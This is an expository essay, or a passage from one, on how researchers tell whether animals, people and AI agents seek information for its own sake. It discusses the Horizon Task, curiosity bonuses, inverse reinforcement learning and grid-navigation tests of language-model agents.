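The pigeons' behaviour suggests that an animal can seek an informative signal without wanting information. On this view, known as conditioned reinforcement, the animal chooses the informative option because the good-news signal attracts it more than the bad-news signal deters it. The monkeys and people may have chosen it for the same reason.

The two explanations make different predictions about bad news. An animal that wants to reduce its uncertainty should value a signal that no food is coming as much as a signal that food is coming, since each settles the question. Pigeons don't seem to seek signals that announce only bad outcomes, according to a review by Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), *To know or not to know?*

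The evidence from rats is harder to interpret. In *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) gave 24 rats a choice between two levers that each led to food half the time, after 10 seconds. For one group, the informative lever produced one sound when food was coming and another when it wasn't. A second group heard only the sound for food and a third only the sound for no food, with silence in the other case. By the end, the groups chose the informative lever 99.8%, 98.8% and 90% of the time, respectively.

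The strong preference in the group that heard only bad news may reflect a desire for information, but it may also reflect the appeal of silence, which signaled food for these rats. They kept their heads in the food tray for an average of 1.76 seconds during the silence, compared with 0.70 seconds during the bad-news sound, so they had learned what silence meant and may have found it rewarding. The group also took longer than the others to develop its preference, which the information account doesn't predict. The experiment is consistent with both explanations, and they can operate together. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016), monkeys' search for cues depended on both.

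Goldfish, however, learn what the signals mean but show no preference for them, according to the 2024 review, so ordinary conditioning may not be enough to produce the preference. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* also points out that the good-news account is less convincing when an animal gives up a lot of food for a signal, because a signal that gets its value from food would then have to be more rewarding than the food itself.

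A related account says that people and animals enjoy looking forward to a reward. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, propose that a pleasant surprise makes this enjoyment, which economists call savouring, more intense. In their model, the weight on savouring is

$$\eta = \eta_0 + c\,|\delta|$$

where $\eta_0$ is the ordinary weight, $\delta$ is the size of the surprise when the cue appears, and $c$ sets how much surprise adds.

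Suppose a reward of 1 comes half the time, and let $S$ be the value of savouring a guaranteed reward of 1 during the wait. Without an informative cue, the agent expects half a reward and feels no surprise, so savouring is worth $\tfrac12\eta_0 S$. With an informative cue, the agent gets good news half the time. If surprise counts only the reward itself, the good news brings a surprise of $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, and savouring is worth $\tfrac12\left(\eta_0+\tfrac12 c\right)S$ on average. The informative cue is therefore worth $\tfrac14 cS$ more than no cue. If surprise adds nothing ($c=0$), the two options are worth the same.

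In the full model the surprise also includes the savouring to come, and Iigaya and colleagues used it to reproduce the pigeons' preference for a 20% chance of food over a 50% chance. A longer wait allows more savouring, so the model predicts that informative cues become more attractive as the wait grows, until the reward is too distant to matter much. Human volunteers in their experiments did prefer advance information more strongly when the wait was longer. Columbia University reports the same pattern in mice waiting to drink.

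This pattern doesn't show that savouring is the cause. A longer wait is also a longer period of uncertainty, so Bennett and colleagues' penalty for doubt would predict the same pattern. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports recordings of human brain activity that are consistent with both accounts. Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’*, offer a third explanation of the monkeys' choices, a small and perhaps automatic bias connected with working memory.

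Bad outcomes are a better test, because nobody savours them. Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred to learn early about an electric shock that they couldn't avoid. An aversion to uncertainty predicts this preference, and savouring alone can't explain it. But Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found in *A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards* that attitudes to information about rewards and about punishments are separable. An observer who has seen an agent give up something for news about a prize therefore can't assume that it will do the same for news about a penalty.

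Evolution may explain why animals have such preferences. Ajuwon and colleagues' review describes a proposal, from research on starlings, that a useful foraging mechanism misfires in the laboratory. In the wild, an animal that learns early that its prey will escape can save time by giving up the chase and looking for something else. In the experiment, it has to wait regardless. If the proposal is right, the preference arose because information was useful, but it can still operate as a goal in itself, since the bird in the laboratory chooses the signal even when it has no use.

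The present evidence suggests that the monkeys want water and also prefer an early sign of how much is coming. This holds whether they dislike uncertainty, like good news or enjoy anticipation. The experiments with food and water can't support the stronger claim that the monkeys want to know things.

### When checking again makes sense

Rechecking a locked front door can be a good way to protect a house, since even a 1% chance that the door is unlocked can make it worth going back. A person who does this may seem to want certainty for its own sake even if they only want the house to be safe.

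That 1% can come from an unreliable memory. Suppose someone forgets to lock the door one day in 20, and there is a 20% chance that the locking they remember happened on another day. The door can be open only if the memory is from another day, and in that case the chance is still 5%, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Someone who has just looked and trusts what they saw gains nothing from looking again, but someone who gives the new memory the same 20% chance of being wrong has as much reason to go back as before. They may keep going back even if all they want is a locked door. The simulated agents that returned to look at an object they had forgotten were in this position.

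The world can also change after a reliable check. If there is a 2% chance each hour that a housemate leaves the door unlocked, the chance that it is unlocked after three hours is about 6%. If a burglary would again cost 1,000, the expected loss is then about 60, so a trip home that costs 50 is worth making. After two hours the chance was only about 4%, so the trip was not yet worth making. An observer who thinks the door stays locked will think the checks every three hours are unnecessary.

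These explanations predict different behavior when the situation changes. Someone who is protecting the house will check less if there is nothing to steal. Someone who can't stand the doubt will still check about as often, but will stop if a camera shows the door all day. Someone who checks out of habit will continue in both cases, because a cue such as leaving the house sets off the checking. The first person wants a safe house, the second wants to feel sure, and the third person's checking no longer serves a goal.

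Research supports both doubt and habit as explanations of compulsive checking. In 2003 the psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy volunteers repeatedly check a simulated gas stove. The volunteers' memory of the last check stayed accurate, but it became less vivid and they trusted it less. Repeated checking can therefore cause the doubt it is meant to remove. Claire Gillan and colleagues found evidence of habit in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock. After long training, these patients kept pressing more than other people did when the shock electrode was disconnected. The task tested avoidance, so it is only indirect evidence that checking is a habit.

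Anxiety also seems to matter. In Bode and colleagues' experiment, more anxious people accepted low pain for useless information more often, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.36 on two anxiety scales. The relationship disappeared at moderate and high pain. Ajuwon and colleagues' review cites a 2021 study that linked both anxious and obsessive-compulsive traits to how people value information they can't use. If these traits also drive checking, some people who check a door may do it to relieve doubt, which also seemed to be why Bennett and colleagues' participants spent their cents.

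### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy TV

The designer of a trained agent can build in a desire for information and specify exactly what earns a reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to early reinforcement-learning systems that rewarded an agent for surprising observations. The agent uses a model to predict its next observation and receives a curiosity bonus proportional to the model's error. As the model learns a place, its errors there shrink and the agent moves on to places it can't yet predict.

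This fails when something is unpredictable by nature, a difficulty known as the noisy TV problem. For example, a room might contain a lamp that is always on and a screen that shows black or white at random. The agent estimates the chance that the lamp is on, and the chance that the screen is white, from its past observations. It counts one imaginary observation of each outcome along with the real ones, so both estimates start at a half. The table gives the average squared error of its predictions.

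| Visit | Lamp | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

An agent that gets a bonus for prediction error will soon leave a lamp it can predict and stay permanently at a screen showing random images. The agent wants observations it can't predict, but an observer might infer that it likes television. It would also be wrong to infer that the agent wants to learn, since it can't learn anything from random images.

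The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in error from one visit to the next. The agent then gets a reward of 0.14 for its second visit to the lamp, 0.05 for its third, and nothing for the screen. It stays with the lamp while it is learning and then ignores both.

Learning progress is harder to measure than error because the agent must compare noisy measurements of its error at different times. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of WorldLLM, a system that keeps a set of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds. The version based on prediction error performed best, and the version based on learning progress did worse because progress was difficult to estimate.

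### A bonus, a drive or a strategy

A curiosity bonus is part of the training process, and the trained agent may not contain anything like it. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a method for training language models, adds a bonus for responses to which the model assigns a low probability. Nobody calculates that bonus after training. The model may still produce more varied answers, but the bonus is evidence only that training rewarded it for unusual responses. To find out whether it now seeks them, we have to look at its present behaviour. The same is true of the starlings, whose preference for early news may have evolved because the news was useful.

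The drive to explore persists if the agent keeps calculating the value of information while it acts. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, an agent first learned a model of a grid of ice, holes and goals. The researchers then froze the weights of its network and removed all reward. The agent still planned by a score that included what it expected to learn, and it formed preferences from the places it visited. It settled into a small area when the map stayed the same, but went on exploring when the researchers kept changing the map. We can fairly say that this agent seeks information for its own sake, though less as the world becomes predictable.

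Exploration can also be a strategy that an agent learns from ordinary reward. In meta-reinforcement learning, designers train an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one without further changes to its weights. Suppose they train an agent on thousands of versions of the café problem, each with ten lunches and a 0.3 chance that the unfamiliar café is good. The agent will learn to try the unfamiliar café first, because that earns 61.5 on average instead of 50. Nobody has rewarded it for learning, so the goal statement is that it wants good lunches and explores to get them.

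This agent can still look curious. If it starts a job with only two lunches and can't tell that the job is short, it will try the unfamiliar café first. That plan is worth 9.5, while always choosing the familiar café is worth 10. An observer who assumes that the agent plans perfectly would conclude that it values satisfying its curiosity at 0.5 or more. But it is using a good strategy in a situation that doesn't suit it, which is also the foraging explanation of the starlings' behavior. An agent trained on jobs of many lengths, and told how many lunches remain, could learn to skip the trial when the job is short.

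### Are language-model agents curious?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that agents built on language models, which can act through tools over many steps, only sample and don't explore out of curiosity, though their developers often describe them as curious or exploring. After training, a language model is a fixed function that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers can make unlikely continuations more common, generate many answers and keep the best, or add retrieved documents to the text, but these methods only change how they sample from the function or what they put into it. On this view, an unusual choice by such an agent is random exploration and weak evidence of what the agent wants to know.

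Amayuelas and colleagues would call a system "curious" only if it meets four conditions. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and what it observes during the task must improve those predictions. It must choose actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve. The improvement must also outlast the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can use at one time. For open-ended work, they add a fifth condition, that the system decides for itself what is worth investigating.

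Their example is an agent studying a new material. A sampling agent generates varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that will best distinguish them. It then revises the hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

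They find many systems fall short of this. Some compute their curiosity bonus from the model's own text, so the bonus measures how varied the answers are and doesn't depend on how the world responds. Others store reflections on past failures or a library of skills, but don't choose actions to improve a prediction. Systems such as AlphaEvolve search very effectively within problems that people have defined, so they don't meet the fifth condition. Amayuelas and colleagues think WorldLLM shows that the other four conditions can be met today.

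The best objection is that language models learn within a task. Their predictions improve as observations accumulate in the context, and some researchers describe this in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that it can meet the first two conditions, but reply that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn from them, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context. They cite one attempt to solve the first problem, in which researchers trained a policy to seek learning progress in a frozen model, but it worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

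They answer two other objections similarly. Agents with tools do interact with their environment, but an agent can run a command and read the result without improving any prediction. Reinforcement learning does change a model's weights, but usually between training episodes, too late to guide the next action in the current episode. They acknowledge that meta-reinforcement learning and continual learning, in which a model keeps updating as new tasks arrive, complicate this reply by bringing learning closer to the moment of action.

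The argument is strongest for systems whose parts researchers can inspect. If a design has no component that scores what an action would teach the agent, the designers didn't build curiosity into it. The argument is weaker for a plain language model, which might calculate such a score inside its network. Amayuelas and colleagues say that curiosity in such cases "has not been demonstrated", which they distinguish from showing that a system isn't curious. Their general claim that current agents only sample is stronger than this standard allows.

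Their definition also draws on a theory, much of it developed by co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which curiosity means improving a lasting model of the world. By that definition, the colour choices of Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys would not be enough to count as curiosity, because each cue revealed only the size of one drink. Psychologists who study the desire for information with no practical use call that behaviour curiosity, or at least something like it. Whether a language-model agent is curious therefore depends partly on which meaning is intended.

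Behaviour can provide some evidence without a settled definition. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found that people explored a range of goals when nobody rewarded them for learning, while most models exploited a single solution or performed poorly. But a system could explore widely because its outputs are sampled, or narrowly because it had learned all it wanted to, so the range of its choices isn't enough to show whether it is curious.

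Amayuelas and colleagues propose a more specific test of whether an agent acts in order to learn. Researchers would offer it actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. They would then remove the signal that rewards learning and see whether the preference disappears. If a system has an explicit bonus for learning, they can switch off that bonus, but in a plain language model they would first have to find such a signal inside the network.

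An agent that fails the test may still seek information constantly because its task requires it. For example, a programming agent may open a configuration file before editing code because it needs the file to make the edit, not out of curiosity.

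## Which experiments hold an agent's uncertainty fixed?

In ordinary behaviour, people tend to know more about the options they like, because they choose them more often. Suppose someone plays two slot machines ten times in all, and each machine's payouts vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The player soon decides that the left machine is better, and plays it eight times and the right one twice. Their estimate of the left machine's average then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with about 5.7 for the right. Researchers call this link between how good an option is and how well the agent knows it the reward-information confound.

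Two players with different goals can make the same choices, so an observer may be unable to tell them apart. One player thinks the left machine pays 8 points more but also wants to learn, and values each point of uncertainty as much as a point of reward. The right machine is 2.8 points more uncertain, so for this player the left one leads by only 5.2. The other player has no interest in learning and thinks the left machine pays 5.2 points more. Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the value of information and reward over time*, suggest that this confound may be why some earlier studies failed to find that people explore on purpose. An experimenter can tell the two players apart by controlling what they know before they choose.

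### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues held the agent's uncertainty fixed in their 2014 Horizon Task, now one of the three most common tasks of its type according to *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*. The player chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts differ by 4 to 30 points, depending on the game. Single payouts vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 8.

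The first four plays of every game are forced, with only one machine available on each play. In some games the player sees one result from one machine and three from the other, and in the rest they see two from each. The results stay on the screen, so the player doesn't have to remember them. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and knows from the start how many.

The forced plays remove the confound only for the first free choice, when the player's preferences have not yet influenced which machine they have seen more of. By the second free choice, players have begun to favour the machine that pays well, so they again know more about it. Wilson and colleagues therefore analysed only the first free choice of each game.

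When that choice is also the last, the player can't use anything it teaches them. A player who prefers the machine they have seen once must then have some other reason, such as a liking for uncertain things or a hunch that the less familiar machine is better. The same reasons apply in a game with six choices, but there the player can also use what they learn. The difference between the two kinds of game therefore measures how much the player wants to learn for use in later choices. If someone picks the less-seen machine in 45% of the short games and 60% of the long ones, the extra 15 percentage points are directed exploration. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that the short games also control for differences between people, since some approach ambiguous options and others avoid them.

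Measuring random exploration requires the games with two results from each machine. Both machines are equally informative in those games, so a player who picks the one with the lower average isn't doing it to learn about that machine in particular. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* defines random exploration as the increase in such choices from short games to long ones.

Wilson and colleagues also fitted a version of the softmax choice rule. Leaving out a term for players who favour the left or right side of the screen, the probability of choosing machine $a$ over machine $b$ is

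$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\dfrac{R_b - R_a + \alpha\,(I_b - I_a)}{\sigma}\right)}$$

$R$ is the average payout the player has seen from a machine. The difference $I_b - I_a$ is −1 if $a$ is the more informative machine, 1 if $b$ is, and 0 if the player has seen both equally often. The bonus $\alpha$ is the number of points the player would give up to try the more informative machine, and $\sigma$ is the noise in the choice. If the player has seen the more informative machine only once, and it paid 3 points less than the other machine's average, they pick it 27% of the time with no bonus and a noise of 3. With a bonus of 8 and a noise of 5, they pick it 73% of the time.

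Wilson and colleagues analysed 30 players, who each played 320 games. In the long games, players were equally likely to pick either machine when the less-seen one had paid 8 points less. The bonus was larger in long games than in short ones for 25 of the 30 players, and the noise was larger for 28. An ideal player would also have a larger bonus in long games, but a smaller one than these players had, and would have no noise. An observer who assumed ideal planning would therefore have to attribute some of the players' interest in the less-seen machine to a liking for it.

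A later version of the task, by researchers from the same group, shows why the short games are necessary. In half of it, the machines took points away instead of adding them. The 34 players in the analysis chose the less-seen machine more often when they stood to lose points, and the increase was about the same in the short games, where learning had no use, as in the long ones. Losses had changed the players' attitude to uncertain options but not their exploration. Someone who watched only the long games might have concluded that losses make people more eager to learn.

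The measure of random exploration is harder to interpret. It counts any choice of the worse machine that the model can't explain, and some of these may come from influences the model leaves out. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* addresses this problem. One way to separate the sources is to give a player exactly the same game twice, since a hidden but consistent influence should produce the same choice both times and real randomness often won't. Variability can also change for reasons that have little to do with exploring. Older adults show less random exploration than younger ones, and *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* attributes this to the threshold at which they commit to a decision.

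Directed and random exploration do seem to be different, however. In the frontopolar study, magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that only directed exploration is related to how steeply people discount later rewards, which makes sense if they use it to get those rewards.

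### Changing how uncertain the options are

The Horizon Task changes how useful information is. The psychologist Samuel Gershman and colleagues instead change how uncertain the player is, and distinguish two quantities. Relative uncertainty is the difference between the player's uncertainty about one option and about the other. Total uncertainty combines both. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the player's beliefs about the two options, and $V$ is how far ahead the player believes the first one to be, the model is

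$$P(1) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\,(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2) + w_3\,\frac{V}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The second term is a bonus for the more uncertain option, and moves the whole choice curve towards it. The third makes choices follow $V$ less closely when the player is unsure about everything. If only the third term matters, with $w_3 = 1$, the player is using Thompson sampling. A player who believes the first option to be 2 points ahead then picks it 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, and only 68% of the time when both are 3.

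In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras tested the model on 116 people. Each machine was labelled "safe" if it always paid the same amount or "risky" if its payoff varied. When one machine was safe and the other risky, players leaned towards the risky one, but how closely they followed the difference in payoff didn't reliably change. When both were risky, players followed that difference less closely than when both were safe, and didn't lean towards either machine. A model with both kinds of exploration fitted better than models with only one. The model comparison matters because players might choose less consistently between risky machines just because they had learned less about them.

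A player might pick the risky machine because they enjoy gambling. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) reduced this problem by making the payouts of both machines equally variable. One machine kept the same average throughout a game, while the other's average drifted, so what a player had learned about it became outdated. In two experiments, with 501 and 484 people, players again tended to choose the machine they had reason to be less sure about. Brain imaging gives some further support to the distinction between relative and total uncertainty. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) found, in scans of 31 people, that activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked relative uncertainty while activity in another tracked total uncertainty.

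### When agents explore the wrong way round

Rats don't explore more when they have longer to use the results, so a longer horizon is not a simple test for information-seeking. Wang, Gerken and colleagues, in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, built a version of the task in an open arena, where a rat ran from a home base to one of two feeders. Each feeder gave a fixed number of drops of sugar water, from 0 to 5, throughout a game. A blinking light first sent the rat to one of the feeders, usually several times. The rat then had one or more free choices, knowing nothing yet about the other feeder in that game.

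The rats tried the unknown feeder 95% of the time after getting 0 drops, and 27.5% of the time after 5 drops. When an experiment mixed games of one and six free choices, its four rats tried the unknown feeder less often in the longer games. An earlier experiment, which gave six rats different horizons on different days, found no reliable difference. But forty people who played a similar game on a computer explored more when the horizon was longer, as in the original task.

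The rats had little to gain by adapting. The table gives the average number of drops a rat could expect if the unknown feeder is equally likely to give any number from 0 to 5 and the rat stays with the better feeder after trying both.

| Drops at the known feeder | One visit: stay | One visit: try the other | Six visits: stay | Six visits: try the other first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 15 |
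| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 24 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 30 | 27.5 |

The best choice differs between the two horizons only when the known feeder gives 3 drops, and even then the rat gains just 2 drops over six visits. So it wouldn't be surprising if horizon had no effect, but this doesn't explain why the effect reversed. Wang and colleagues suggest that rats, which have to run for every reward, may settle for a feeder that is good enough, and that a rat with many choices left may be in less of a hurry to explore. Short games may also make the world seem unstable, since the feeders change more often, and rats may explore more in an unstable world. In a control experiment where the feeders gave a random amount on every visit, the rats did explore more. But their choices also became noisier, which had not happened in the short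 games, so instability can't be the whole explanation.

People also sometimes avoid what they know least about, even when their only task is to learn. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a game in which 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On each turn they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. They had to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. They earned money only in a test at the end, so no table was more rewarding than another while they explored, and their choices should depend only on what they wanted to learn.

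People usually chose the table they were less sure about. But when they knew very little about either table, which was roughly one turn in five, they strongly preferred the one they knew better. As a result, they gathered information more slowly but decided faster, without harming their learning. The researchers think people do this to spare their limited memory and attention. Someone who returns to a familiar option may only be putting off a difficult comparison, so an observer can't assume that they like it or have no interest in the others.

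### Separating the café from the news about it

The Horizon Task combines two of several possible designs, equal information and a single choice. Each design rules out only some explanations of the newcomer's visit to the unfamiliar café B.

The most obvious design is full observability, in which the agent can see everything relevant. If the newcomer had eaten at B every day for a month before starting the job, they couldn't be going there now to try it out. Their choice between the cafés would show which they prefer, but it wouldn't explain why someone without that experience goes to B. Someone who had been sure they would love B and someone who had only wanted to find out would both eat at A once they knew that B was bad. An agent with full information may also still act in order to think, as the Tetris players did, or go back to look at something it has forgotten.

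Experimenters can instead equalise the information. If the newcomer first gets two free lunches at each café, they would have no reason to visit B just because they know less about it. They might still explore because they are unsure about both cafés, but this would no longer favour B as long as they had learned equally much about each. But if A serves the same meal every day and B's cooking varies, two lunches are enough to judge A but not B, just as one play is enough to learn what a safe slot machine pays.

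An agent that makes a single choice, such as where to eat lunch on the last day of the job, has no later choice in which to use what it learns. The newcomer could still go to B out of curiosity or because they like surprises. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the monkeys and pigeons chose signals they couldn't use. The newcomer also has to believe that it is the last day, since someone who expects a contract extension still has a reason to try B.

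Making the information useless has a similar effect but lets the agent keep choosing. Suppose another café will replace B tomorrow. The newcomer still has nine lunches to plan, but nothing they learn about B will help with those. Unlike a single choice, this keeps the task the same length, so boredom or pacing can't explain a difference. Nussenbaum (2024) describes evidence that people explore uncertain options more when what they learn can improve later choices. Among 163 adults, sensitivity to the value of information seemed to reflect how much people used information to guide those choices.

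Curiosity and habit may still affect choices in this design. When the feeders gave random amounts, the rats had nothing to learn, yet they tried the other feeder more on the first free choice than on later ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rats may have been drawn to the other feeder's novelty or carried over a routine from earlier training.

Offering the same information by another route also removes curiosity as a reason to choose B. On the first of ten days, someone offers the newcomer a free taste of B's food if they have lunch at A. A newcomer who thinks B has a 0.3 chance of suiting them expects a ten-day total of 63.5 from A with the taste and 61.5 from lunch at B. If they think the chance is 0.7, the totals are 81.5 and 83.5. They learn the same thing either way, so the options differ only in today's meal, and the gap of 2 is the same as on the last day of the job. Nora's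 calculation, which was wrong on an ordinary first day, is now right. If the newcomer turns down the taste and goes to B, Nora can be 88% sure that they expected to like B more than A.

This is probably the best design for the café, though it depends on the two routes being equally informative. A taste of the food won't tell the newcomer how long the queue is or whether the room is noisy, and they may not trust a sample that B prepared specially. If the newcomer gets the taste before choosing where to go, an observer will learn whether they like the food, but not what they had hoped for.

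Experimenters who can't control the information can let the agent learn fully and see whether the behaviour fades. If the newcomer still has lunch at B in the fifth week, they are unlikely to be trying it out. If they have stopped, they may have gone to learn about B, but they may also have expected to like it and been disappointed, or grown tired of the menu. To test the first explanation, the experimenter could change B's chef and see whether the newcomer comes back. The design takes time, and it can fail if the agent forgets or the café keeps changing, because then there is always more to learn.

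The last design moves the object and the information about it to different places. Suppose that for a week the office canteen serves B's food, and the only review of B hangs in the library. A newcomer who wants the food will go to the canteen, and one who wants to know about it will go to the library. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka used the same logic when they swapped the two colours, and their monkeys followed the information. But the agent needs time to learn the new arrangement, and out of habit it may keep going to the old place for a while, whatever it wanted there. Someone may also visit the canteen to learn about the food by tasting it. The test is therefore most convincing when the agent can learn nothing more from the object itself.

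### Choosing the environment

These designs test a few explanations at a time. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that, under strong assumptions, an observer who can repeatedly change the agent's surroundings can recover its whole reward function.

They separate two reasons why behaviour doesn't determine rewards. One is that the same incentives can be written in different units. Four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can tell them apart, and there is no need to. An agent that values everything equally can't be identified either, since any behaviour suits it. The other reason is that a particular environment may never reveal what the agent wants. In one of their mazes, the agent takes the shortest path to a square called x, and some of these paths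 go through a square called y, which may be worth nothing to the agent or a little. By moving the walls, the observer can make the agent choose between them. If it goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y is worth something, and the observer can begin to estimate how much.

An observer with complete control over the environment can proceed in two stages. In the first, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or cross to the other state in the pair. The agent values the state it chooses at least as much as the other. One environment can contain many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

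In the second stage, the agent can either remain in one of the other states or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst with probability $1-p$. If the agent stays, the state is worth at least $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer then raises or lowers $p$ and repeats the experiment, halving the range of possible values each time, and does this for all the states at once. With 8 states, three experiments find the best, three find the worst, and seven more determine the values of the others to within 0.01, for a total of 13. With 1,000 states, the total is 27.

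Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was wrong about some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.97 if the mazes were generated at random and 0.27 if the experimenter chose each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea, aiming to infer rewards that still apply when the agent faces a new task.

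The method assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, that its rewards depend only on its state and stay the same throughout, and, in the main result, that the observer can see what it would do from every state. To behave optimally, the agent must know its surroundings. A mouse in a new maze explores dead ends to find out where they lead, and an observer who applied the method to these first runs would conclude that the dead ends were rewarding. The mouse should therefore practise each maze before the observer records it, as Giles and Chan's results also suggest.

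Practice doesn't solve the problem of curiosity. A reward for learning depends on what the agent already knows, so the same square can be rewarding one day and worthless the next. Amin and Singh's agents can't have such a reward, so an observer who applies the method to a curious animal will have to treat its curiosity as a reward for reaching particular squares.

### Information supplied and beliefs held

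A weakness of all these experiments is that the experimenter controls the information the agent receives, but the agent's choices depend on what it believes. Two people who have seen the same results from two slot machines may believe different things about them because they started with different expectations.

Suppose a player of the Horizon Task expects machines to pay about 50 on average, give or take 10. The first machine has paid 40 once, and the second has paid an average of 40 over three plays. The player should trust the single result less, and so estimate the first machine at 43.9 and the second at 41.8. If this is their only free choice, they should pick the first machine purely for the points. If both averages had been 60, they should pick the second. Researchers from Wilson's group gave this kind of explanation for the results with losses, in which players seem to have started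 out too optimistic about losses and too pessimistic about gains.

Expectations may also have affected the results of Cogliati Dezza and colleagues, who used three decks of cards. In some games, the forced plays showed players four cards from one deck, two from another and none from the third. When the decks had the same average reward, players chose the unseen deck 68% of the time. They chose it 80% of the time in games where the average was about 30, but 56% of the time in games where it was about 50. Players who had learned from earlier games to expect a reward between 30 and 50 would think the unseen deck was better than the others in the first case and worse in the second, so the 56% is better evidence of exploration than the 80%. The players also didn't know how many free choices they would have, so the researchers couldn't compare horizons.

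In their second experiment, Fan and colleagues asked players at the end of each game to predict a machine's next payout and rate their confidence. The predictions agreed fairly well with those of an ideal learner who had seen the same payouts (correlation 0.72). Confidence should fall as the ideal learner's uncertainty rises, but the correlation between them was only −0.24. People with more physical symptoms of anxiety also underestimated the difference in uncertainty between the two machines, and they explored less. An observer who assumed that these people judged uncertainty accurately might conclude that they cared less about learning.

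Fan and colleagues worried that frequent questions would change how people explored, so they asked about confidence only at the end of each game. They therefore couldn't tell whether a player's confidence at a given moment had led to the next choice. The card-table researchers instead used an ideal learner as a stand-in for people's beliefs. They found that people were more accurate, and more confident in their correct answers, when the ideal learner would have been less uncertain, which makes this substitution reasonable.

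Animals can't describe their beliefs, so experimenters have to infer them from behaviour too. Wang and colleagues used high and low sounds to tell rats whether a game would be long or short. The rats behaved differently after the two sounds, so they had learned that the sounds meant something. But they might have learned that a low sound meant the feeders would change sooner, not that it meant they had only one choice.

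How an agent gets its information can also matter. In some games, a light sent the rats to one feeder before their first free choice, and in others they chose the first feeder themselves. In both cases they had visited one feeder once, but they were more likely to switch to the other if the light had sent them to the first. Perhaps rats learn differently from their own choices, or perhaps they chose a feeder they already favoured from earlier games. If they did, a free first choice brings back the confound that the forced choices were meant to remove.

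## What do controlled tests of language-model agents show?

Researchers who study people and rats can control what their subjects see, but they have to infer what the subjects believe, and they can never put a subject in exactly the same position twice. Agents built on language models are easier to test. A researcher can record every word the agent receives, rerun the agent from the same point hundreds of times, change one sentence of its instructions, and sometimes read something like a belief from the model's internal activity.

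### A grid with nothing hidden

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent's goals in a fully observable environment so that exploration wouldn't complicate the results. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, moved one square at a time through small grids of walls and open squares, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It received the whole grid as text at every step, so the researchers could calculate the best move from any square, and a move away from the goal couldn't be a search for it.

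Arghal and colleagues had first tried covering the grid in fog, which lifted only from squares within three steps of the agent and in its line of sight. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, revisited squares and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger OpenAI model, avoided the walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. The models' written reasoning was almost always about the next step and hardly ever about earlier ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or were only weakly pursuing the goal, so they kept the grid visible.

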